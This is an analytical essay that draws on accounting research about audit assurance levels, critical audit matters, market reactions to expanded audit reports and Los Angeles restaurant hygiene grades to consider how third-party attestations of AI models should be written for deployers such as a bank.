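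The evidence that the gap is wider for limited assurance is also weaker than it may appear. Bhaskar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test, which they used because they had predicted the direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They treat the auditors' answers as what auditors believe, not as the truth, so the auditors could have been too cautious. KPMG, which sells assurance, gave the researchers a grant. The finding that reasonable assurance removes the gap could help it sell more of that service, though this does not make the finding wrong.

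The set-up probably made students look better informed than ordinary readers. Participants had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before continuing, with feedback and another try after a mistake. The limited assurance report also stated that its scope was substantially less than that of an examination. The students were still overconfident relative to the auditors after reading that statement and answering the questions correctly.

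*Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types*, an Egyptian experiment published in June 2026, gives some idea of what happens without such help. It collected responses from 87 MBA and doctoral business students about a fictional renewable energy company. The researchers first explained the assurance levels, then showed every participant a limited assurance report followed by a reasonable one, and asked them not to look back once they started answering. Of the 87, 39 failed to identify the level they had seen. The researchers excluded them, and the remaining 48 responded more favourably to reasonable assurance.

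The experiment excluded 39 of its 87 graduate business students because they lost track of the assurance level shortly after reading an explanation of it. For anyone designing an AI attestation, that confusion is more interesting than the main result, which comes from the remaining 48 students and is less dependable. All the participants saw the stronger report second, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected, and excluding the confused readers removed the people most likely to show no effect.

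These results conflict less than they appear to. Readers mostly ranked the levels of assurance correctly when researchers made sure they noticed the level, or when both kinds of report spelled out the contrast. Shareholders saw no difference when Roebuck and colleagues left them to infer the amount of assurance from a description of the work. The 792 shareholders are a partial exception, because they recognised a high-assurance report as stronger. Changes in report wording over two decades may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

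A deployer that has only one attestation is in much the same position as Low and Boo's participants, who each read one report and had nothing to compare it with. Collecting attestations from three developers would make differences in assurance level easier to see, if the assessors use the same labels.

### Explaining what the assessor promises

A reader can know that one report is weaker than another and still expect too much of both. In *The ISA 700 Auditor’s Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), Gold, Gronewold and Pott tested whether explanations reduce such expectations. ISA 700, the international standard for audit reports, had been revised to include explanations of the responsibilities of auditors and managers. German auditors and users of accounts read a summary of a company's accounts with either the full audit report or only the auditor's opinion.

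The two groups largely agreed about managers' responsibilities and the reliability of the accounts. They disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanations did not narrow that disagreement. In an earlier conference paper, *Financial Statement Users’ Perceptions of the IAASB’s ISA 700 Unqualified Auditor’s Report* (2009), the same researchers studied experienced auditors, financial analysts and students in Germany and the Netherlands. There too the explanations failed to reduce the gap, and in some respects they made it worse.

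Gold and colleagues suggest that the opinion alone may give users enough information, which would favor summary certificates. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the extra text explained what audits in general involve and did not include what a particular auditor had tested or found. A reader who has seen one such general passage has little reason to study the next. A developer should therefore expect little from adding a standard paragraph on the limits of AI assessments, but the experiment does not justify leaving out specific limits, such as the assessor not having tested in Vietnamese.

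The contrasting statements in Low and Boo's experiment were also standard text, but they worked. The results probably differ because readers had to judge different things. Low and Boo asked how much assurance a report gave, and a sentence comparing the two levels helps directly with that. Gold and colleagues asked about the auditor's duties, on which people already had firm views. The experiment with the water target fits both results, since students ranked the levels correctly but were still more confident than auditors in the lower one.

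Auditors and readers may agree more easily on what a report's words mean than on how much work they imply. In their review of earlier studies, Bhaskar and colleagues note that auditors and investors came to agree on what the standard phrase "true and fair view" means, but not on how much work an auditor should do before signing a clean opinion. They also cite recent evidence that expectation gaps shrink over time as investors' understanding improves. AI attestations are new, so their first readers will not have had time to develop that understanding.

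Professional readers can also have trouble with assurance reports. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of disclosing the threshold above which auditors treat an error as material. The main experiment had 246 professional investors, and two further experiments had 91 participants in total. The researchers varied whether the investors were considering debt or equity and whether the company was public or private. They found no consistent evidence that investors used the threshold in their decisions, and the investors' understanding of materiality did not match what regulators had assumed.

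In the bank example, the assessor called all three exceptions immaterial. This experiment suggests that publishing the threshold behind that judgment would not by itself help the bank much. A financial auditor can at least state the threshold as a sum of money, whereas an AI assessor would have to explain why leaving two of eight languages untested was immaterial. The bank would probably learn more from the names of those two languages.

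If explanation does little, an assessor can do the work that readers already assume it has done. The students and auditors in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment agreed about reasonable assurance, perhaps because the fuller work it requires was close to what the students had already imagined. For AI, an assessor can do this only for controls it can test to that standard, such as release approvals.

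### What added detail does to attention, decisions and blame

Researchers have learned most about detail from a change in financial audit reports. For decades, these reports contained little beyond a standard opinion. Auditors of many listed companies now also describe *key audit matters* (*critical audit matters* in American rules), the issues they found especially difficult or significant, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades. A key audit matter differs from an exception because the auditor may have found nothing wrong. An AI assessor might similarly report that the misuse filter was the hardest control to judge and explain how they judged it.

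Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) used eye-tracking to see how paragraphs on key audit matters change what people read. They varied whether the audit report had key audit matters, whether it had one or three, and whether it gave an overview of the auditor's procedures for each. Readers who saw key audit matters turned sooner to the related parts of the accounts and gave them relatively more attention. But when the report had several, readers gave less attention to the rest of the accounts.

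Whether this helps depends on what the auditor highlights. If the bank's assessor singles out language coverage, the bank will probably find the missing tests faster. But it may also skim past the list of controls that customers must run themselves, which the assessor did not highlight because nothing had gone wrong there. If the bank's engineers have loosened the filter, that list matters more than any of the three exceptions. An assessor who highlights a few findings should therefore put the customer's duties beside them. Eye-tracking records where people look, but someone who looks at a page for longer may be studying it or struggling with it.

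Lenders' reading habits may be closer to a purchasing team's. Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues tracked the eyes of professional loan officers examining the accounts of a company in financial distress. The officers searched for information differently depending on whether the auditor had warned that the company might not survive, and on whether a Big Four firm had signed the report. In the Egyptian experiment, by contrast, the type of assurance provider, an audit firm or another kind of firm, made no significant difference.

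Both results could be right. The Egyptian groups had only 25 and 23 members, too few to detect a modest effect, and they gave opinions about a company's sustainability claims. The loan officers were doing a version of their own job, and the researchers measured how they searched rather than what they decided. Neither experiment covers readers who have never heard of the assessor, as is the case for many AI deployers.

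Plain writing helps some readers more than others. *The joint effect of investors' trait scepticism and the familiarity and readability* describes an experiment on key audit matters that also used eye-tracking. Readable text made the report communicate better to less sceptical investors when the subject was unfamiliar, and to more sceptical investors when it was familiar. A simpler description might therefore help a citizen who trusts AI companies and knows little about misuse filters, while a sceptical newcomer may need some knowledge of the subject before clear writing helps.

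Added detail can change decisions as well as attention. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) recruited business school graduates who invest in individual stocks and analyse companies' financial data. Those who read a critical audit matter were more likely to change their investment decision than those who read a standard audit report or those who read the same information in the managers' footnotes. The effect was smaller when the auditor added a paragraph on how the matter had been resolved.

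The comparison with footnotes is useful for AI because developers already publish a good deal about their own safety testing. For example, a developer might state in its documentation that it has not tested the filter in Vietnamese. If deployers behave like these investors, they will take the same gap more seriously when an assessor reports it, so the developer's disclosure would be a poor substitute for the assessor's.

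The effect of the resolution paragraph is relevant to how a report describes exceptions the developer says it has fixed. A developer will want the report to mention that it has since tested both languages. That note should reassure the bank more if the assessor checked the new tests than if the assessor only repeated the developer's claim. A hurried reader may miss the difference, so the assessor should state who verified the fix. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe measured whether investors changed their minds, but not whether they made better decisions. An exception that sounds alarming but is harmless could lead a bank to make a worse decision.

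Detail also affects whom people blame when something goes wrong. Suppose fraudsters use Vietnamese to get past the filter and some of the bank's customers lose money. The bank could complain that it had no warning if the assessor had published a clean certificate, but if the report had named the missing tests, the assessor could reply that the bank knew about them.

The University of Texas at Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016) describes research by its business school suggesting that disclosing critical audit matters could reduce auditors' risk of litigation, although auditors had feared the opposite. A critical audit matter could act as an implied disclaimer of the auditor's responsibility for the area it covers. Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues developed this argument in *The forewarning effect of critical audit matter disclosures involving measurement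 uncertainty* (2020), in which business students stood in for investors.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016) also found that people held the auditor less responsible after such disclosures, but Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) and Backof, Bowlin and Goodson (2022) found that people held the auditor more responsible. Both reactions make sense, because a warning gives investors a reason to be careful but also shows that the auditor knew where the risk was and had a chance to look harder. Which reaction is stronger may depend on how the report describes the auditor's response and on what later went wrong.

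AI assessors will have to decide which weaknesses to list before anyone knows how courts will treat those disclosures. If they believe that warnings protect them from liability, they have a reason to list every weakness they can imagine, and a bank would have to find the missing Vietnamese tests among fifty remote possibilities. Assessors who think warnings expose them to liability have a reason to write as little as the standard allows. A required format that separates actual exceptions from general cautions would limit both problems.

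### A short version on top of a long one

A layered format is meant to serve both hurried and careful readers. Emami-Naeini and colleagues have studied security and privacy labels for internet-connected devices, with a short first layer and a detailed second one. An AI attestation could work similarly, with a half-page summary for everyone and a control-by-control report behind it. SOC 3 and SOC 2 reports already form a rough pair of this kind, but the public SOC 3 report leaves out the exceptions.

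The experiments on assurance reports bear only indirectly on this design. Janvrin and colleagues found that investors considered combined reports harder to understand than separate ones, and the sustainability information in them less credible and reliable. This gives some support for keeping documents separate, but their combined report covered two subjects, sustainability and finance, whereas a layered attestation covers one subject at two levels of detail.

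The eye-tracking results have a clearer implication. Readers follow the signposts they see first and may neglect the rest, so the first layer needs to mention anything that could change a decision, even if the evidence sits in the second. The level of assurance also belongs in the first layer, with the contrasting sentence, since so many of the Egyptian students could not recall it after a few minutes. For the bank, the first layer might read:

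> "We provide limited assurance, which is based on much less work than reasonable assurance requires. Our report covers one model version from January to June 2026. We tested 40 controls and found exceptions in three: access reviews, language coverage of the misuse filter, and notices of model changes. Customers must keep the filter at its recommended setting, but we did not test whether they do."

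These invented lines give the bank reasons to open the second layer without telling an attacker which languages to try. They would also take a member of the public less than a minute to read. The format's weak point is that readers may not go on to the second layer. A bank that never opens the full report learns no more than it would from a summary alone, and if the developer demands a confidentiality agreement first, some smaller deployers will not bother to sign one. A useful trial of a layered AI attestation would therefore record how many deployers open the second layer and whether they find the entries relevant to them, as well as whether they like the format.

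A first layer can also reassure people too much. The British focus groups wanted quick, recognisable marks, and a summary with a famous name on it may lead readers to stop when they should read on. This is a reason to put the exceptions near the top, where readers who stop early will still see them.

### How closely these readers resemble a procurement team or a citizen

An investor in an experiment usually works alone, reads one short report and answers questions about confidence or value. A procurement team can include a lawyer, a security engineer and the manager who wants the product, and it can send questions to the developer, run its own tests and take weeks. Such a team should make fewer of the mistakes that students make, especially if one member knows how assurance works, since Low and Boo's better informed readers needed less help. The loan officers and the 246 professional investors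 are the participants most like a procurement team, and the results for those investors give reason to doubt that professionals understand everything an assessor discloses.

A team's procedures may also change how much the level of assurance affects its decisions. Hoang and Trotman (2021) found that investors valued a company more highly when its sustainability disclosures had reasonable rather than limited assurance, unless they were prompted to evaluate its financial and non-financial performance separately. Procurement teams often score price, performance and security separately. If the same pattern holds for them, a stronger attestation might raise a product's security score but have little effect on which product they buy.

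A larger difference is that an investor's main options are to buy, sell or stay away, while the bank can also restrict the model to English, add a second filter or negotiate a longer notice period. A control-by-control report is mainly useful for making such decisions, and an experiment that measures only confidence cannot detect them. The best outcome for the bank may be that it changes the plan for its own service even though its confidence in the developer stays the same. A finding that detail does not change confidence would therefore be disappointing for investors but might hide a real benefit for deployers.

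Length alone seems unlikely to impress or put off careful readers. In the experiment on the water target, some participants learned that the company reported on 28 sustainability topics and others that it reported on six. The number of topics did not significantly affect anyone's confidence in the water claim, although auditors thought the managers behind the longer report more credible. But participants saw only a list of the topics and read just the water disclosure in full, whereas readers of a long AI report would have to find the relevant claim among many others.

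The company in that experiment had also obtained assurance voluntarily. Students tended to find its managers more credible when the managers had chosen the higher level of assurance, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. A deployer might likewise find a developer more credible if it volunteers for deeper assurance work. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply where the law sets the level, because readers then cannot infer anything about the managers from it.

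Researchers could test AI attestations more directly with materials like those in the bank example. They could give each procurement employee either the certificate, the summary report or the control-by-control report, then ask whether to launch the chat service in Vietnamese and what to do first. The correct answer would depend on facts in the report, so the researchers could count good decisions instead of averaging confidence ratings. A second group could answer on behalf of a bank that operates only in English, to test whether the same exception deters a buyer it doesn't affect.

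Unlike the participants in these experiments, members of the public do not have to read the report. Gray, Turner and colleagues (2011) ran focus groups with finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, auditors and nonprofessional investors. The people who use accounts often misinterpreted terms such as "reasonable assurance", "materiality" and "sampling". The nonprofessional investors said they get financial data from secondary sources and do not look for the auditor's report. These investors have their own money at stake. Someone deciding whether to ask a bank's chatbot a question has less reason to look for a report, and would most likely learn about an exception from a news story.

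## Market data from the move to longer audit reports

Before the reforms that introduced key audit matters, investors reading an audit report needed only to check whether the company had passed. Posner, of the law firm Cooley, describes the old British version as two paragraphs of boilerplate. In 2013, Britain's Financial Reporting Council began requiring auditors to disclose the risks of material misstatement in the accounts and how they applied materiality, as *Is expanded auditor reporting meaningful?* explains. International standards introduced a similar requirement from 2016, and American rules from 2019.

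These reforms amount to a natural experiment in replacing a certificate with a more detailed report. Researchers did not choose which companies got the longer reports, but they can compare companies because the rules applied to some before others. Share prices also reflect what investors do with their own money, so researchers need not rely on surveys.

### What auditors now describe

In the United States, a critical audit matter is an issue that the auditor raised, or should have raised, with the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. It must concern a material part of the accounts and have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment", according to PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022). PCAOB, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of American listed companies.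 The international standards define key audit matters similarly, but without the explicit link to a material item.

For a company that has bought several rivals, a critical audit matter might read like this invented example:

> "We identified the value of goodwill as a critical audit matter because it depends on management's sales forecast, which was difficult to judge. We tested the controls over the forecast, compared it with past sales and consulted valuation specialists."

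Goodwill is what a company paid for its acquisitions beyond the value of their identifiable assets. A reader learns from this paragraph which part of the audit was hard and what the auditor did about it, but not whether the forecast looked cautious or optimistic. The rule allows American auditors to report the outcome of their work but does not require it.

British reports often go further. *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* (Ho, 2026) describes PwC's report on Rolls-Royce's 2024 accounts, in which PwC discussed the estimates behind the company's long-term contracts and added that it agreed they were "materially appropriate". An ordinary audit opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so this statement gives investors a conclusion about the estimates that they would not otherwise have had.

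### Prices and trading barely moved

To look for a reaction, researchers measure how far a company's share price moves, or how heavily investors trade, in the days around the release of its annual report. They compare this with what is normal for the company. But an annual report contains a lot of news besides the auditor's comments, so they also need companies whose audit reports did not change, for comparison.

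Suppose trading on the release day is 20% above normal at every company before a reform. After the reform, it is 26% above normal at companies with the new reports and 25% at the rest. Economists using the difference-in-differences method would attribute one percentage point of the increase to the new reports, because trading also rose by five points at companies without them.

Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, studied the four years around the British reform. They compared large companies that had to switch with companies that kept the old report, and found no significant change in investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. Such tests could miss a small effect but would probably detect a large one.

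The American evidence is similar. The PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020) covers the first year of the rule, when it applied only to companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares. The regulator's staff collected 2,420 audit reports and found no evidence in stock market data that investors, on average, responded to the new content. The rule began to apply to smaller companies in December 2020, and the staff found no systematic response there either.

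*The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) used difference-in-differences and found that companies made significant changes to the footnotes of their accounts. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the paper, critical audit matters generally gave the market no new information, although investors reacted negatively to matters they had not expected. *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report* (Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the longer reports in Hong Kong contained little that was specific to the company or relevant to its value.

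However, *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?* reports that information asymmetry, the gap between what better and worse informed investors know, fell significantly after the British reform. The reform also expanded audit committ​ee reports, so the longer audit reports may explain only part of the fall.

*Critical Audit Matters* (2022) examines large American companies' reports from July 2019 to May 2020 and finds that companies with more extensive critical audit matters had significantly more volatile share prices. *Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024), which attributes that study to Klevak, Livnat, Pei and Suslava, reports that analysts also disagreed more about these companies and that their shares earned lower returns. The researchers suspect that investors mistook a long description of audit work for a sign of a risky business.

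That interpretation is plausible but hard to prove, because auditors write more about complicated companies, which may be riskier, and because the period includes the start of the pandemic, when share prices swung sharply. If the researchers are right, an AI developer that discloses 40 controls in detail could look more dangerous than a rival with a one-line certificate. A common format for all developers would reduce that disadvantage.

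The weak response is puzzling because investors keep asking for this kind of information. In a 2022 PCAOB survey of 53 investors, 57% had seen a critical audit matter, up from 31% in its 2020 survey. Among those who had read them, 80% used them to identify a company's risks. Several wanted less generic wording and the results of the auditor's tests. At most about 30 respondents had read one, so the percentages are rough, but their requests match those of the regulator's investor panel.

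### Was the information already public?

Low awareness could explain a slow start, though a share price can move when only a few large investors read a document. Researchers have tested other explanations for the weak response to the British reports. They found no delayed reaction in prices over longer periods, and so no sign that investors had needed time to digest the new material. Tests of value did not support the idea that auditors had written about risks with no bearing on a company's value. The evidence did suggest that investors already knew about the risks before auditors disclosed them.

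That is easy to believe of listed companies, which publish regular results, describe their main risks and answer questions from analysts who follow them full time. In PCAOB's 2022 survey, seven of the 24 investors who gave reasons for or against using critical audit matters said they would not use them, generally because the annual report already contained the same information. The negative reaction to unexpected matters also fits, since one would expect surprises to move prices.

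If prior knowledge were the whole explanation, longer reports should matter more at companies that investors know little about. This can be tested on London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which lists smaller and riskier companies. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) studied the second wave of the British reform, which reached AIM in 2017. A conference version, *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, reported only a marginal rise in trading around annual reports, and that result was fragile.

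The research on information asymmetry found the opposite pattern, with larger falls in asymmetry at companies investors knew less about. These findings need not conflict, since one concerns how much people trade and the other how unequally they are informed. Still, the AIM result suggests that detail does not always have an effect where information is scarce. Fewer professionals follow small companies, and even surprising information in a report has no effect on people who don't read it.

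AI deployers usually have less information than investors in a large listed company. AI developers have published little about what assessors found, and no industry of analysts tracks how misuse filters perform each quarter. In the bank example, the bank could have learned about the missing Polish and Vietnamese tests only by asking the right question or running its own tests. The exception for those missing tests would therefore be much more like an unexpected audit matter than a familiar accounting risk.

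The "already public" explanation is therefore a poor reason to expect detailed AI attestations to be useless. That may change if developers begin to publish the same facts in their own documentation, though an assessor's confirmation could still add something. For now, the AIM result suggests a different worry, that too few deployers may have someone able and willing to read the report.

### How the wording became routine

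Auditors have gradually reported fewer critical audit matters. The table shows the average number per report, based on PCAOB data. The last figure in each column covers less than a full year.

| Year under the rule | Large companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.69 | 1.23 |
| Second | 1.61 | 1.12 |
| Third | 1.43 | Not yet reached |

Smaller companies have fewer critical audit matters per report, so adding them would by itself have lowered the overall average, but the number also fell within each group. Accounting Today's *CAMs disclosures decrease since 2020* cites an analysis of more than 22,000 audit reports by the software firm Ideagen, in which the average fell from 1.51 in 2020 to 1.34 in 2022. Hood (2026) reports in *Is one CAM per audit report enough?* that the average is still falling toward one.

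Reports that list fewer matters are not necessarily worse. Auditors may have learned to pick out the hardest issue, and the eye-tracking experiment found that listing several matters can draw attention away from the rest of the accounts. The choice of topics is more troubling. In the first year, revenue, goodwill, other intangible assets and acquisitions made up more than two-fifths of all matters at large companies. These are difficult areas, but investors already know that goodwill, for example, is hard to value.

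The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, which advises the regulator on investors' interests, complains that many auditors use the same topics every year. Lynn (2026), in *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs*, quotes the panel as suspecting that auditors fear revealing something management would rather keep private. The panel wants more critical audit matters (CAMs) per report, topics that are less routine, and a requirement to describe what the auditor concluded.

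Auditors' comments make the suspicion more credible. In the PCAOB's 2020 survey of 902 engagement partners, the auditors in charge of individual audits, 139 commented on the effects of the rule. Nineteen said they felt pressure to identify at least one critical audit matter even though they thought none qualified. Seven said that audit committees strongly preferred matters similar to those of other companies in the industry. About half of the 139 thought the new paragraphs gave investors little of value. Partners with a grievance may have been more likely to comment, but their complaints show how a paragraph meant to describe one company can end up describing its industry in general.

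British reports suggest that auditors can avoid this. Jared Goodman, a pension fund manager, nominated a paragraph on Compass Group's uncertain taxes for the panel's list of the most useful matters. He told the panel that British reports often give conclusions, figures and the auditor's own perspective, which American reports usually lack. The panel's other two choices concerned Rolls-Royce and Boeing, whose auditor, Deloitte, was unusually specific about the cost of fixed-price contracts. But the panel chose from only 20 nominations covering 11 companies, so its choices are examples of good reporting and don't show how common it is.

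Better wording may also affect prices less than its supporters hope. British reports were more specific than American ones, yet Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant market reaction to the British reports. Even a specific, well-written account of a risk may not move prices if investors already understand that risk.

The American regulator has not settled the question. In June 2026, it asked the public why the number of matters keeps falling and whether their content should improve, according to *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026). It also raised the concern that the definition excludes some difficult areas of an audit that investors might benefit from hearing about. The CAQ, a body that represents auditors, recommended against a new standard-setting project on the subject, according to the summary of its letter in CAQ (2026). FEI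 Daily's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment* reports that a group of corporate finance executives asked the regulator to evaluate whether the disclosures help users at all.

As of November 2026, PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* notes that stakeholders disagree about how useful critical audit matters are, and plans only a further review before any decision on research, standards or guidance. In 2020, the PCAOB had expected to carry out a comprehensive review in 2024.

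AI attestations could easily become routine in the same way. A developer may comment on the draft, and an assessor will be tempted to reuse any sentence that previous clients accepted. With only a few leading developers, each one's lawyers can read the wording that the others allowed. Unlike most audited companies, developers can also cite security as a reason for vagueness.

For the bank's misuse filter, a routine paragraph might say:

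> "Testing the misuse filter required significant judgment because harmful requests vary widely. We reviewed the developer's testing procedures and inspected a sample of records."

A specific one might say:

> "The developer tested the misuse filter in six of the eight supported languages. We repeated 50 of its tests and obtained the same result in 48."

Both examples are invented. The routine paragraph would still be true with another developer's name, and probably with another year. The bank learns from the specific paragraph that it should ask about languages and that the assessor did some independent testing, but it doesn't learn which languages the developer missed.

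A control-by-control report offers some protection because every entry needs a result, whereas the writer of a critical audit matter can leave the result out. But an assessor can still write routine entries, and a developer can keep awkward controls off the list. Rules for AI attestations should therefore require findings, including what went wrong and what the assessor did to check. A rule that only requires a description of difficult areas would probably produce good paragraphs in the first year and copies of them later. Developers change their models often, so a deployer has reason to suspect an attestation that reads the same as last year's.

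### What companies and auditors did differently

Detailed reports can change what companies and auditors do even if they don't change investors' minds, because companies and auditors know in advance what they will have to publish. In the PCAOB's 2020 survey, 39% of engagement partners said a company had changed its financial disclosures or other reporting because of critical audit matters. Only 3% said they had changed their own audit procedures, and 2% said the company had changed its internal controls.

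The people who prepare the accounts reported less change. Several told the regulator they had compared their planned disclosures with the auditor's draft, but none reported making significant changes. In the 2022 analysis, about a quarter of partners in the later survey reported changed disclosures, and most of these said the company had added detail or made minor changes to match the auditor's wording. Executives might not call such changes significant, even though the edits would give investors a better footnote.

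The footnote changes found by Burke and colleagues fit these surveys, but they do not explain why prices did not move. Investors receive the footnotes and the audit report together in an American company's annual report, so prices should have moved if the better footnotes had contained important news. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the changes did not significantly affect how investors saw the companies.

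The British reform may have improved the accounts themselves. Some researchers found that companies' profits contained fewer unusual accounting adjustments after the reform. Such adjustments are a common sign that managers have manipulated the figures. Companies also became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, which can be another sign. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits, perhaps because investors trusted the numbers more. The researchers found no significant change in audit fees or in how long audits took.

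These results seem to conflict with Gutierrez and colleagues' finding that audit quality did not change. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on indirect signs, and different signs and comparison groups can give different results. The fuller audit committee reports may also have encouraged managers to be more careful. British accounts may therefore have improved, but this is less certain than the absence of a large market reaction.

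AI developers might also act before publication. If the bank's developer knew that the assessor would report the missing tests, it could run them in Polish and Vietnamese, or edit its documentation to say that it had tested only six languages. The American surveys suggest that companies edit their documents far more often than they change their controls. Even the edit would help the bank, which could then add its own safeguards, but it would not make the filter safer for other customers who failed to notice it. An AI developer may be able to run a missing test more easily than a company can rebuild its financial controls, so AI developers might make real changes more often than those companies do.

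The American reform cost large companies little. Engagement partners estimated that the work took about 1% of audit hours, and the PCAOB found no increase in fees at large companies. Each of the four biggest audit firms spent about $6.5 million on preparation and training up to April 2020, or roughly $8,000 per listed client, based on an average of 788 clients per firm.

Smaller companies paid somewhat more. PCAOB found that their audit fees rose by 3.0% and audit hours by 6.6% in the first year, though partners attributed only 1.6% of hours to critical audit matters. The estimated increases may partly reflect other changes during the pandemic, although PCAOB staff looked for such factors. PCAOB considered the increases economically small either way. Its staff found no sign that auditors took longer to issue their reports, and fewer than 2% of partners in the 2020 survey said the rule had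 restricted what they told audit committees.

This is good evidence against the claim that writing up an assessor's findings is too expensive. An AI assessor has already done the tests, so the extra writing should be a small part of the total cost. But the figures leave out security review and redaction, which auditors of ordinary company accounts seldom need. The evidence on candour applies less well to AI, because an audit committee has to talk to the auditor, while an AI developer can often narrow or refuse an assessment.

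### What share prices leave out

A share price reacts to information that changes the expected value of a whole company. The two untested languages would hardly affect the value of a large AI developer, even if the news surprised every investor, so stock market data would show no effect in the case where the detailed report was most useful to the bank. Some of the harm from a misused model also falls on people who neither own shares nor buy the product, and the share price reflects that harm only to the extent that investors expect the developer to pay for it.

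Even investors use audit reports for more than trading. Respondents to the PCAOB's 2020 survey used critical audit matters to prepare questions for managers and to understand the accounts. An investor who gets a reassuring answer from managers may not trade.

Market data are better at testing some of the larger claims about disclosure. If longer audit reports had regularly exposed serious unknown problems, share prices should have moved sharply, and they did not. The data therefore count against promising that a detailed AI attestation will transform how outsiders judge a developer. They are much weaker evidence about whether a particular deployer will find the one entry that matters to it, and they have almost no bearing on people who use a bank's chatbot but own no shares in the company behind it.

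Researchers could use the same method but measure deployers' behavior instead of share prices. When one developer starts giving its customers control-by-control reports and another continues to provide only a certificate, researchers could compare how many of each developer's customers, before and after the change, ask about exceptions, change their filter settings, run their own tests or postpone a launch. Large deployers' purchasing and security departments already keep many of these records, but the deployers would have to agree to share them.

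## What happened where certificates and audit findings were made public

Share prices can show whether investors care about a longer report, but not whether the report makes anything safer. Some other disclosure schemes allow a better test, because researchers could compare a published grade or certificate with events the assessor didn't control, such as hospital admissions or junk email. In others, the best evidence is what the public version of a report left out, or how few reports were published.

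### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grade on a card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but now diners could see the result as a letter grade before they sat down.

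Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants' hygiene grades were made public. Restaurants' revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before, but now it was about 5% higher with an A than with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

The hospital data mattered most because they helped distinguish between two possible explanations for the higher scores: restaurants had cleaned their kitchens, or inspectors had become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Hospitals had no stake in the grades, so fewer admissions suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner.

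Some cities in the county adopted the rule months late, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene in these restaurants improved nearly as much as it did where display was compulsory. Grossman's unravelling argument predicts this result when sellers have a standard format for disclosure, but the restaurants may also have improved because they expected the rule to become compulsory soon.

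The finding on hospital admissions became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades afterwards, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Officials and commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Scholars who doubted most disclosure rules treated restaurant grading as a model of simple disclosure.

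Ho and colleagues reproduced the result using the original source of hospital data, then showed that the cards had probably not caused it. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994. The main source appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and illness fell across the region for the rest of the decade. This decline looked like an effect of the cards because Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, too late to show the peak, and because they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that had escaped the outbreak.

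Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, yet the estimated effects were just as large as in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie's model also had a flaw. To account for general changes in hospital use, it compared food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers. The model allowed the two kinds of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed they shared one trend in the comparison area. Food-borne admissions were in fact falling everywhere while the others were rising. The table shows the results with the rest of Southern California as the comparison area. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions,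 so −0.28 means a fall of about 24%. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness: change in Los Angeles minus change in neighbouring counties | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders: the same comparison | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Effect attributed to the grades | −0.28 | +0.02 |

The original model used a single averaged trend, a slight fall, for both food-borne and other illnesses in the neighbouring counties. Los Angeles then seemed to have an unusually large drop in food-borne illness and an unusually large rise in other illnesses, and the model's estimate of the grades' effect included the whole gap. When each kind of illness has its own trend, Los Angeles looks just like its neighbours.

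In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the fall relative to central and northern California but accepted that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline began in 1994. Any benefit should also have appeared in Los Angeles first, but it appeared everywhere in the model within the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors could have reached only some of the county's 20,000 or more restaurants. The salmonella outbreak is a much better explanation.

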